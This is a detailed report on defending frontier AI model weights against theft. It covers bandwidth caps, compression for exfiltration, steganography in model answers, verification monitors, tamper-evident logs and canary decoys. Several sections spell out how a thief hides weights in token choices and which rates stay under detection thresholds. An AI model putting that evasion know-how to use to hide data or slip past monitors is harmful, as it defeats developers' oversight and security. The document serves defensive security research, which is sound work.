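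No public service of that size could operate under such a limit. A research cluster that holds an unreleased model might, because it has no customers and its staff mostly need results and graphs from it. The scheme is also less useful for small files. Rinberg estimates that a team of about 20 people working with AI agents sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day. A customer's private adaptation of an openly available model may be only 10 to 200 megabytes, which would take 20 minutes to seven hours to send out at that rate. The custom models on Fireworks' platform could be of this kind.

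### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic has described such limits more openly than any other developer. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights, and called them more experimental than its other measures. The controls had already forced the company to find out how data leaves its systems, which it said had helped it detect and respond to problems. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company, but it had not reached that point when the report was published.

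Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the controls as a way to make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also listed central monitoring for anomalies. Neither document gives the size of the cap, so outsiders can't put it into the formula. Publishing it would help a thief choose a transfer speed less likely to be detected.

Anthropic still listed bandwidth limits among ten controls in August 2026, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of the report blacks out caveats to six of the ten without identifying which. Bandwidth limits may be among the six, and the caveat could be anything from a temporary exception to an unprotected site. Anthropic also expects protection to become harder as it adds computing power at providers whose security varies. Each new site needs its own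 limit, and a thief could choose the site with the loosest one.

Anthropic doesn't claim that these protections would stop a state that targets it specifically, and says no frontier developer could make that claim. A cap on outgoing data limits skilled spies as much as amateurs, provided that the intruder can't alter the equipment that enforces it. Greenblatt therefore wants several independent counters on the outgoing cable, some using hardware from different makers, and a cable that physically can't carry more than the permitted amount.

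Anthropic plans to remove the connection in the longer term. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and that it planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security to go with them.

### Compressing the weights

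Every estimate of how long the theft takes falls as the file gets smaller. In *Aggressive Compression*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how small the file can get if the thief doesn't need to run the compressed version. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that works immediately, but a thief can take a badly damaged copy and repair it later on other machines.

The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and matches each group to the nearest entry in a shared list of typical patterns, so the thief only has to send the entry's number. It then does the same for the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains them briefly on ordinary text. For the smaller test model, this training took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number its developer had used.

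The tests used two versions of Qwen2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and scored them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. The models start at 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 56.5% |
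| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The smaller model is almost undamaged after compression by a factor of 14, which the paper rounds up to 16. The larger one loses 22 points at a factor of 11. The comparison is unfair to the larger model, which had only a twentieth as much repair text, but the table doesn't support the paper's suggestion that larger models are easier to compress. That suggestion is based on the average error in the individual weights, which stayed low for a 70-billion-weight Llama model even at 0.1 bits per weight, which would be compression by a factor of 160. Nobody tested the compressed Llama model on an exam, and a model's abilities can be damaged even when the average error is small.

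*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika (2024), reported compression of up to 16 times. The 2026 abstract gives a range of 16 to 100 times, but the factor at which a tested model kept its abilities has hardly changed. Both papers conclude that compression shortens a theft from months to days.

That conclusion comes from a version of the basic formula for a thief who smuggles the weights out in answers to fake customers:

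days = (model size × compression) ÷ (data per user per day × fake users × share of each answer that carries stolen data)

The model is a guess at GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief has up to 200,000 fake users and uses up to a tenth of each answer. With those upper limits, the formula gives:

| What the service sends | Uncompressed | 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
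| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

"Months to days" describes the second row. Neither Qwen2 model could be compressed by the factor of 32 without clear damage. The number of fake users matters as much as the compression. With 2,000 instead of 200,000, stealing the compressed weights through text would take 51 years. The type of traffic has the largest effect, so Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the ones that produce images and sound, so that its connection needs to carry only text. They also tried training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

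Another calculation gives the thief's chance of finishing if the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day. Sending the weights out through text would succeed 0.2% of the time if they were uncompressed and 83% of the time if they were compressed. If the daily chance of noticing were 1%, sending compressed weights would succeed only 15% of the time. Nobody has measured this daily chance at any developer. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same however fast the thief works, and it leaves out the heavy computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's servers, which might reveal the theft.

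### Drives that people carry out

None of these calculations apply to a thief inside the building. A drive that writes one gigabyte a second can store a terabyte of weights in 17 minutes, and carrying it for an hour is equivalent to transferring the data at an average of 2.2 gigabits a second, without using the network. The server might record that someone attached a drive, and a camera might show who did, but these records help only if someone checks them.

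Greenblatt thinks that if upload limits succeeded, the remaining route would be to carry the weights out physically. He imagines a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Only people would come out, so the operator would have to destroy broken drives on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer. A metal detector could still miss a storage device made without metal.

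## Experiments on detecting weights hidden in model outputs

Even a developer that tightly limits outgoing data has to let the model's answers to customers through. If a thief who controls an inference server hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customer accounts, the developer could detect the theft only from the choice of words in those answers.

Hiding data in model outputs, known as steganography, works because a language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. It writes one token at a time, picking each at random from candidates with different probabilities. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely. Normally the server chooses between them by chance, but a compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice who knows the rule can read the bit, while anyone else sees a fluent answer. A free choice among n tokens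 can carry log₂(n) bits, so a choice between two tokens carries one bit, and a choice from a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens carries about 16.

### Looking for strange text

In 2024 Karvonen proposed running a small language model over all outgoing data and flagging text that it finds surprising. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂(p))

Here p is the probability that the small model gave to each token. If it gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Weights written out as random-looking words would score far higher than an ordinary answer. The filter takes little compute and can run after the answer is sent, so customers don't have to wait. Karvonen thought a developer could tolerate many false alarms. Even if it let out 100 megabytes of flagged text every day, stealing a two-terabyte model this way would take 20,000 days.

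A commenter objected that a thief who controls the choice of tokens can hide data in text that reads naturally, and that compressing the answers gives a firmer limit. Karvonen replied that the filter would work best against an intruder who controls only some of the machines, and that natural text holds less hidden data, though he had no figures. The filter would probably catch a careless thief, but it can't distinguish a word such as "big" chosen by chance from the same word chosen to hide data.

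### Regenerating the answer

The developer, unlike an outside reader, can recompute what the answer should have been. A server's random choices come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, uses this in a four-step check.

1. A gateway between the inference server and the customers records each question, answer and seed, and the exact version of the model.
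2. A separate, trusted verification server picks a random sample of these records, which the thief must not be able to predict.
3. The verification server runs each question and its finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. This is 3 to 10 times faster than writing the answer.
4. It applies the recorded seed at each position and compares the token that an honest server would have chosen with the one the customer received.

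Tokens can fail to match without tampering or a fault, because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens still matched exactly, and that the rest usually involved only two or three candidates.

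In one common sampling method, the seed yields a number between 0 and 1, and each token occupies a stretch of that range equal to its probability. For example, if "the" occupies 0 to 0.60, "a" 0.60 to 0.90 and "its" the rest, an honest server whose seed yields 0.30 will choose "the" regardless of rounding. If the seed yields 0.599, rounding might turn "the" into "a", but not into "its". The verification server scores each token by how likely rounding was to produce it. "Its" would score badly in both cases, although a perplexity filter would let it through because it is an ordinary word.

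### How much can stay hidden

Rinberg's team described the theft as a game. The thief's server receives the seed and a random string of n bits that stands in for the weights. It writes an answer, and a checking program called the warden either flags the answer or lets it pass. If the answer passes, an accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from it. The thief wins if the whole reconstruction is correct.

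An answer that passes can contain only tokens that the warden accepts. If it accepts |A₁| different tokens at the first position, |A₂| at the second and so on, then

hidden bits ≤ log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + …

A position with two acceptable tokens can hide one bit, and a position with only one can hide none. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a 500-token answer can hide at most 10 bits. This limit holds for any encoding the thief uses, because an accomplice can't distinguish more strings than there are acceptable answers. It assumes that the accomplice knows the seed and the model's probabilities, so a real thief would probably send fewer bits.

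The team measured the limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 real chatbot prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. The team therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's top candidates before any randomness was applied. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if it passes this test and "dangerous" if it fails.

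With both tests, hidden data on that model stayed below 0.5% of what the output could carry. A service that sends one terabyte of text a day could then leak at most 5 gigabytes a day, and a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to steal instead of one day.

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who uses every bit of the output, which would turn the answers into gibberish. The thief in *Aggressive Compression* hid data in at most a tenth of each answer, so the slowdown relative to that thief is about 20-fold. If the thief also compressed the model to 100 gigabytes, stealing it would take 20 days at the maximum undetected rate.

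The per-token false-positive rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one wrongly flagged token, and at 1% nearly all would. At either rate, a busy service would get too many false alarms if it sounded an alarm for every flagged token.

The developer needs to check only a small share of its traffic. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99^460 is about 1%. But this works only if the check can tell a tampered answer from a normal one.

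### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief changes few tokens and, where possible, only those that rounding could have changed. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, by Ines Ortega-Fernandez and two co-authors, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of complete honest answers, depending on the model. An alarm triggered by any mismatch would therefore go off constantly. A rule that flags fewer honest answers only delays the false alarms, because even one that wrongly flags 5% of them has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 answers.

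The paper's alternative is an e-process, a running score that grows as consistent evidence accumulates. Rounding mostly affects near-ties between the two leading tokens. When they were almost level, 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the gap between them was widest. For each answer, the monitor therefore records whether a mismatch occurred at or above each of seven gap sizes, starting from zero.

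For each size, the monitor first uses honest answers to estimate q, an upper limit on how often such an event happens without tampering. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor calculates

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. λ works like the stake in a bet that the server is dishonest. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers and reduces it to zero when events are no more frequent than q.

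If q is 10% and the stake stays at 2, each answer with an event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and each answer without one multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. On an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

| Events in 20 answers | Calculation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as expected from an honest server | 2.8² × 0.8¹⁸ | 0.14 |
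| 4 | 2.8⁴ × 0.8¹⁶ | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2.8⁸ × 0.8¹² | 260 |

None of the eight events in the last row would be remarkable alone. The monitor averages the evidence for the seven gap sizes and sounds the alarm when the average reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Adding 0.5% for the possibility that q was set too low, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

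### Results against two kinds of thief

The paper tested the monitor on four open models against two kinds of thief. One can't see the seed, so it doesn't know which token the verification server will expect. The other knows the seed and changes tokens only at near-ties, at three rates. Each run had 250 answers, and each percentage below is the share of 1,000 runs in which the monitor raised an alarm.

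| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: low rate | Middle rate | High rate | Hidden bits per token at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.030 |

In every run, the monitor caught the thief who lacked the seed, and it never flagged honest answers. But all the runs for each setting used reshuffles of the same 250 answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be.

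For comparison, the authors applied the token classes from *Verifying LLM Inference* and raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This rule never detected the thief who lacked the seed, and it raised an alarm on nearly every honest run. *Verifying LLM Inference* had left open how to combine flagged tokens, so the result is stronger evidence against this alarm rule than against the underlying score.

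The results for the thief who has the seed matter more, because an ordinary inference server does its own sampling and so has the seed. Keeping the seed from a compromised server requires a separate, protected machine to do the sampling.

The monitor almost always missed that thief on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both use a mixture-of-experts design, as many large models do. Their honest answers contain more mismatches, including some at wide gaps, which makes the thief harder to detect. The authors warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. All four are also far smaller than a frontier model.

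The monitor could probably do better with more honest data. The authors estimated q from only 125 answers per model. Under their formula, an event that never occurred in those 125 answers gets an upper limit of 5.6%, so a thief could trigger it in one answer in 20 without adding any evidence. With 12,500 honest answers, the limit would fall to about 0.06%. A large developer could collect that many quickly, but the extra data wouldn't help with events that are common in honest answers.

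How much a missed thief could steal depends on how many of the answers reach the accomplice. If 16 bits per token is the maximum, the highest rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B is about 0.19% of the output. For a service that sends one terabyte of text a day, 100 gigabytes of weights would take:

| Share of the output that carries hidden data | Accomplice receives all answers | Accomplice receives 1% of answers |
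|---|---|---|
| 10%, the upper limit in *Aggressive Compression* | 1 day | 100 days |
| 0.5%, the ceiling in *Verifying LLM Inference* | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| 0.19%, the undetected rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53 days | 14 years |

To receive everything, the accomplice would have to intercept other customers' answers. A thief limited to fake accounts would need years even at a rate that the monitor missed, so such checks could make stealing a whole model through text impractical without ever detecting the theft. But at 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only that key.

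### Removing the noise

If the verification server could reproduce the rounding, the thief could no longer use near-ties to hide data. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that widely used inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together were the same, except in a few routines for models stored at reduced precision. Most of these conditions rarely change, so to make the check a simple pass or fail, the developer would mainly have to record how many requests were processed together at each step.

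The verification server may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, including a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Another approach is to make the results independent of the number of requests. Cankaya cites one such method that slowed the service by about 20%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's claim that its version adds very little overhead. Exact reproduction has not yet been shown to work across a frontier developer's whole mixture of chips and software.

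### What the checks depend on

The developer has to be able to trust the verification server, and has to guard the extra copy of the weights it holds. The server needs to send out little more than the results of its checks, so the developer can isolate it far more strictly than a server that answers customers. Anthropic describes research on "confidential inference", which applies confidential computing to answering users' requests, and gives weight security as one of the main reasons for it. Confidential computing could also protect the verification server.

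The gateway also has to record every answer accurately. If the thief can send an answer that the gateway doesn't record, or make it record a different one, the verification server won't check the text that the customer received. The seeds also have to come from a source that the thief can't influence, because otherwise the thief could choose words by choosing seeds.

The e-process needs a calibration period when the developer knows that the server is honest. If an intruder was already hiding data during that period, the monitor's baseline would include the intruder's mismatches. Brickstorm's intruders stayed for 393 days on average, so a developer can't assume last month's answers were clean. Calibrating on a freshly installed and isolated set of machines would be safer.

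The 1% limit on false alarms also applies only while the model, software, chips and mix of customers' questions stay the same, and a commercial service changes all of them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the smallest deviations on Qwen3-30B-A3B were hard to separate from noise when the check used a different type of chip, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect them with matching equipment.

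Many services also generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. Neither Rinberg's team nor Ortega-Fernandez's tested this method. Some versions accept any of several tokens at the same position, which leaves more room for hidden data.

Finally, the checks cover only the text of the answers, and the experiments did not include images, sound or video. Data could also leave through the timing of replies, a backup, an employee's account or a drive. Rinberg's team recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer a recorded question, and says its scheme can't protect weights by itself.

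Even a correct alarm would not establish that weights had been stolen, because the same checks also detect software faults. Faults are much more common than thefts, so staff would reasonably suspect a fault first. They would have to find out whether the mismatches were concentrated on particular machines or accounts, and whether those accounts belonged to real customers.

### Whether anyone uses them

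No frontier developer appears to have announced that it regenerates its models' answers to look for hidden weights. There are signs of interest, though, especially at Anthropic, whose employee Keri Warr co-wrote *DiFR* and the papers by Rinberg's and Ortega-Fernandez's teams. Rinberg's team also thanks a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but doesn't name a company.

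An incident in 2025 suggests that Anthropic was not routinely regenerating a sample of its answers to check them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a fault kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The fault went undetected for weeks. Such checks would probably have exposed it, unless the verification server was running the same faulty software. A thief who hid data by choosing between almost equally likely tokens would have caused much less visible damage.

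## Audit logs and decoy files: what they would reveal

Checks on a model's answers can catch a thief only while the data is leaving. A log of who read the weights can expose a theft years later, as Google's logs exposed Ding's first uploads once somebody searched them. The log must cover the right events, and the thief must not have altered it. The developer can also plant a decoy, which is a file or password that no honest person would use. Using it sets off an alarm, so nobody has to search the logs first.

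### What a complete record would contain

An ordinary file log may record little more than the account, the file and the time. To reconstruct a theft of weights, a developer would want more detail about every read.

| Field | Invented example | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person or program | Evaluation job started by engineer 212 | Whether the account's owner had a reason to read the weights |
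| File or key | Checkpoint 41,000 and its fingerprint | Which model is at risk |
| Machine | Server 7 in cluster B | Whether the weights reached a machine that should not have them |
| Approval | Engineer 88, at 14:02 | Who else can confirm the purpose |
| Amount read | 1 terabyte | Whether the reader took all of the file or a part |

The amount of data read matters because, without it, opening a file and copying it can look the same in the log. If a server loads a one-terabyte model once and the log shows two terabytes read, someone may have made a second copy. An employee taking 10 gigabytes at a time would need 100 reads to copy the model, and a log without amounts would show only 100 openings of a file the employee opens every day.

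A log of whole-model reads would be small. A service that runs 500 copies of a model and reloads each once a week produces about 26,000 such reads a year. A developer could keep the entries indefinitely, and a program could compare each one with the list of planned restarts. But the log covers only the read, so the developer would need network records to find out where the data went afterwards.

### Detecting a rewritten log

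An intruder who controls the log can delete the entries that matter, as Volt Typhoon did. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent the deletion, but it lets somebody else discover it. Suppose a log has four entries, and the third records a theft:

1. 09:00, a training job reads checkpoint A.
2. 13:20, an evaluation job reads checkpoint A.
3. 02:10, a maintenance account reads checkpoint A.
4. 09:00, a training job reads checkpoint B.

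A hash chain links each entry to all the earlier ones, in the same way that measured boot links the fingerprints of startup software:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4)

If the intruder changes or removes entry 3, h₃ changes, and so does h₄, which depends on it. Anyone who wrote down h₄ beforehand can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

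The drawback is that an auditor has to recalculate every later link to confirm that the final value covers an early entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the fingerprints in pairs.

| Value | Calculation | After someone alters entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | H(entry 1) | Same |
| b | H(entry 2) | Same |
| c | H(entry 3) | Different |
| d | H(entry 4) | Same |
| ab | H(a, b) | Same |
| cd | H(c, d) | Different |
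| Root | H(ab, cd) | Different |

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor the entry, d and ab. The auditor calculates c from the entry, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the root. The proof needs two extra values for a log of four entries and 20 for a log of a million, because each doubling of the log adds one. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out this use of trees in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They calculated that in a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

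Neither structure is enough if the developer keeps the only copy of the root, because the intruder can replace entry 3, recalculate c, cd and the root, and leave an internally consistent log. The developer therefore has to send each new root to outside witnesses that the intruder doesn't control, such as an auditing firm or another company. The root is a short number, and nobody can learn anything about the entries from it, so sharing it doesn't give away the developer's research.

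The witnesses also need to check that a growing log still contains its old entries. When the example log grows to eight entries, the new root is H(old root, root of entries 5 to 8). The operator sends the root of entries 5 to 8, and the witness hashes it with the old root it already holds and checks that the result matches the new root. If the intruder has rewritten entry 3, the new root was computed from a different old root, and the intruder could not feasibly find a value to send that would produce a match.

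Witnesses have to compare roots with one another, because an intruder could otherwise show each of them a different history. An intruder who controls the logging machine can also change or delete an entry until the developer sends out the root that covers it, so sending roots once a day leaves up to 24 hours for tampering.

The best-known public system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers began after an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's websites in 2011. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine. Public logs now list these certificates, so website owners can look for ones they never requested. Apple applied the idea to AI with Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024. Apple publishes the fingerprint of each version of its AI server software in an append-only log, and a customer's phone sends its request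 only to a server that can attest to running a listed version.

In both systems, someone refuses to proceed without a log entry. Google's Chrome browser, for example, rejects new public certificates that lack proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. Stolen model weights, however, run equally well whether or not the theft was logged.

### Events that never reach the log

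A tamper-evident log proves that nobody has altered an entry since the witnesses received the root. If the maintenance account in the example had copied the weights without passing through the system that writes the log, the log would contain three entries and a valid root, and the witnesses would detect no problem. An intruder could do this by cloning a virtual disk, as the Brickstorm intruders did, or by reading the weights from the memory of an inference server that had loaded them legitimately hours earlier. An entry can also be false from the start. If the thief used a colleague's password, the log would name the colleague and still pass verification.

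One remedy is to record network traffic at a point the intruder can't avoid. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a separate facility for checking. The proposal is meant for verifying international agreements on AI, where the suspect is the data centre's operator rather than an intruder.

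A developer could use the same equipment to detect theft. If the taps recorded a block of outgoing data that none of the developer's own systems could match, then unexplained data has left the network. A connection averaging one gigabit a second would generate only about 346 megabytes of hashes a day, at one 32-byte hash per megabyte. But the developer would also have to keep the 10.8 terabytes of data sent each day, or be able to recreate it, for as long as it wanted to run these checks. The checks would still miss weights hidden in the words of an answer, because the developer can account for the answer itself.

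### Keys that only a logged service can release

The developer can also make the log a condition of reading the weights, much as Chrome made logging a condition of accepting a certificate. It stores the weights only in encrypted form and leaves the keys with a separate service. A request would go through these steps:

1. A person or program asks for the key to a particular checkpoint and gives the machine and the purpose.
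2. A second person approves the request, using a separate device.
3. The service writes an entry in the log, sends the new root to the witnesses and waits for them to acknowledge it.
4. The service checks the machine's software by attestation and sends the key in a form that only that machine can use.

An intruder needs the key to use a copy of the encrypted file, and requesting it leaves a log entry that the witnesses already hold. A theft can go unrecorded only if the intruder takes the weights from a machine that has already received the key, takes over the key service itself, or uses an unencrypted copy left elsewhere. The developer therefore has far fewer places to watch, if it has found the stray copies that RAND warned about.

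Two-person approval also forces a thief to deceive or recruit a second employee. RAND recommends supervised access for everyone at its strictest security level, and Anthropic listed two-person authorisation for access to its weights among the protections it announced in May 2025. The protection depends on the second person checking requests carefully. A colleague scanned Ding's badge in California while Ding was in China, and someone willing to do that might also approve a request without asking many questions.

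Five hundred servers might send 1,000 key requests a month. At two minutes each, approving them would take a person 33 hours, nearly all of it spent on plainly legitimate requests, so the approver would likely become inattentive. A developer would probably approve planned restarts automatically and require the second person's approval only for requests by staff, in which case a thief would do better to imitate a restart.

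The log of key requests would help most after a company discovers an intruder. Suppose the company learns that someone had access to 40 of its machines for a year, and the log lists only three of them as having received a key. Investigators could concentrate on those three machines and the models whose keys they received, but they would still have to find out whether the intruder read the weights from memory there.

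### How a decoy model file works

Security staff call a planted file, link or password of this kind a canary token. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how to put one inside a model file. The method relies on pickle, a common format for saving objects in the programming language Python. Many older model files use this format. Besides numbers, a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. This is normally a security problem, since a tampered file can run any code on the machine that opens it.

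NVIDIA uses the weakness to detect theft. The developer gets a unique internet address from Thinkst, a company that sells canaries, and adds a few instructions to the model file that look up this address. It then leaves the file where no authorised user is likely to open it. If a thief copies the file and loads it, the model works, but the thief's machine also looks up the address through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory service. No one else has any reason to look it up, so Thinkst alerts the developer.

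The alert can come months after the theft and from a machine the developer has never seen, which makes this one of the few methods that could reveal the later use of a stolen file. It fires only if several conditions hold:

- The thief takes the marked file and not another copy of the model.
- The thief loads it with software that carries out the instructions.
- The machine can reach the DNS when that happens.
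- Nobody has removed the instructions first.

A careful thief would probably fail to meet at least one of them. An intelligence service that suspects stolen files of containing hidden code can open them on a computer with no internet connection, or extract the numbers with a program that doesn't run code in the files. A thief who reads the weights from a server's memory gets only the numbers. The canary also needs a pickle file, but NVIDIA recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which store numbers and a description of them but no code. It offers the canary to organisations that have other reasons for keeping pickle files. A developer could put the decoy in pickle and its real models in safetensors, but the odd format might make the thief suspicious.

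### Decoys inside the developer's own network

The developer can avoid depending on the thief's machine by raising the alarm when someone reads the decoy. In the storage system that holds the real weights, it could place several files of the same size with plausible names and random contents. Suppose there are d decoys and one real file, and a thief who can't tell them apart copies them one after another. The real file is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so the chance that the thief reaches a decoy first is

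d ÷ (d + 1)

A thief who copies one file at random from a set containing the real weights and nine decoys has a 90% chance of taking a decoy. Nine fake one-terabyte files would cost little to store, but the 90% figure depends on the weak assumption that the thief can't tell the files apart. The inference servers load the real file every week, so an intruder who studies users' habits, as Volt Typhoon apparently did, could read its location from the servers' settings. An employee who works on the model already knows the location.

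The decoys also work only if legitimate users and programs rarely open them. NVIDIA says that well-placed decoys produce few false alarms, but backup programs and security scanners may read every file in a store, setting off the alarm each time they run. The developer could exempt these programs, but a thief using a backup account could then read the decoys without setting off the alarm.

Many of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that decoys would work. The best controlled evidence comes from *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and three co-authors. More than 130 professional red-team testers each attacked a test network over two days. Some networks contained decoy machines, and the experimenters told only some testers that deception might be in use. The decoys hindered the testers, most of all those who had been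 warned. This counts against the idea that decoys stop working once attackers know about them. But a state group may have a year to learn its way around a network, far longer than the testers had. The experimenters also compared only how far the testers got, and didn't ask them to pick out a real weight file.

Planted passwords and keys catch a wider range of intruders, because a thief has to try a key to find out what it opens. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that worked through a set of bait servers over six days, stole 53 fake Amazon Web Services keys, and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July 2026, and a fake one among them would have raised an alarm as soon as an agent tried it. Whoever ran the rented machines wanted AI services that somebody else would pay for,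 and a thief who wanted only the weights might leave the keys alone.

### The Dragos experiment

The largest published test of canaries in the AI industry concerned customers' prompts. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million requests to widely used AI services, each containing unique web links and working AWS keys that opened only empty accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Because each secret appeared in only one request, Dragos could tell from its use which model, intermediary and privacy setting were involved (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*). HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

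Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest theft was in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, tried to add their own users to the accounts, and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. According to KBY Technologies, the attackers also got keys from requests that the provider had refused and never passed to a model. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as the requests entered the provider's network. If so, a log on the machines that run the models would not have recorded the theft.

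According to a Reuters report in The Standard, links in requests led Dragos to identify MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, as the requests' destination. Somebody later opened those links.

| What Dragos observed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Links opened two to three days after the request, from a connection in Singapore | Someone or something had stored the links | Whether a person saw them |
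| The same pattern only when requests went to MiniMax's own cloud, and not when other companies ran its models | The links passed through MiniMax | Who opened them |
| One link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the request, opened from Beijing and Shanghai | A person had the link | Who posted it, and how they obtained it |
| Attempts to download private software code that requests had mentioned | Someone had learned where the code was | Who it was, and whether they got any code |

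MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages that reached it through other providers, and had automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it hadn't kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. It found no evidence in the requests it examined that conversations had reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, a US provider that had forwarded requests to MiniMax, said this matched its own finding that the links were opened after the requests had gone to MiniMax.

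An automatic scan could plausibly explain the links opened from Singapore, since security software does open links to test them. It could also explain how the Feishu link survived for 24 days. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt, because Dragos had given the provider only its first eight characters, but a stored list of links would have been enough. A scan doesn't explain why someone posted the link in a chat, and MiniMax did not address that or the attempted downloads of code in its statement.

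The two findings differ in strength because Dragos planted different decoys, links and keys. A scanner can open a link, but trying a stolen key and then adding a new user is hard to explain innocently. A developer planting canaries near its weights would also have to choose between links and keys, and keys would produce fewer ambiguous alarms.

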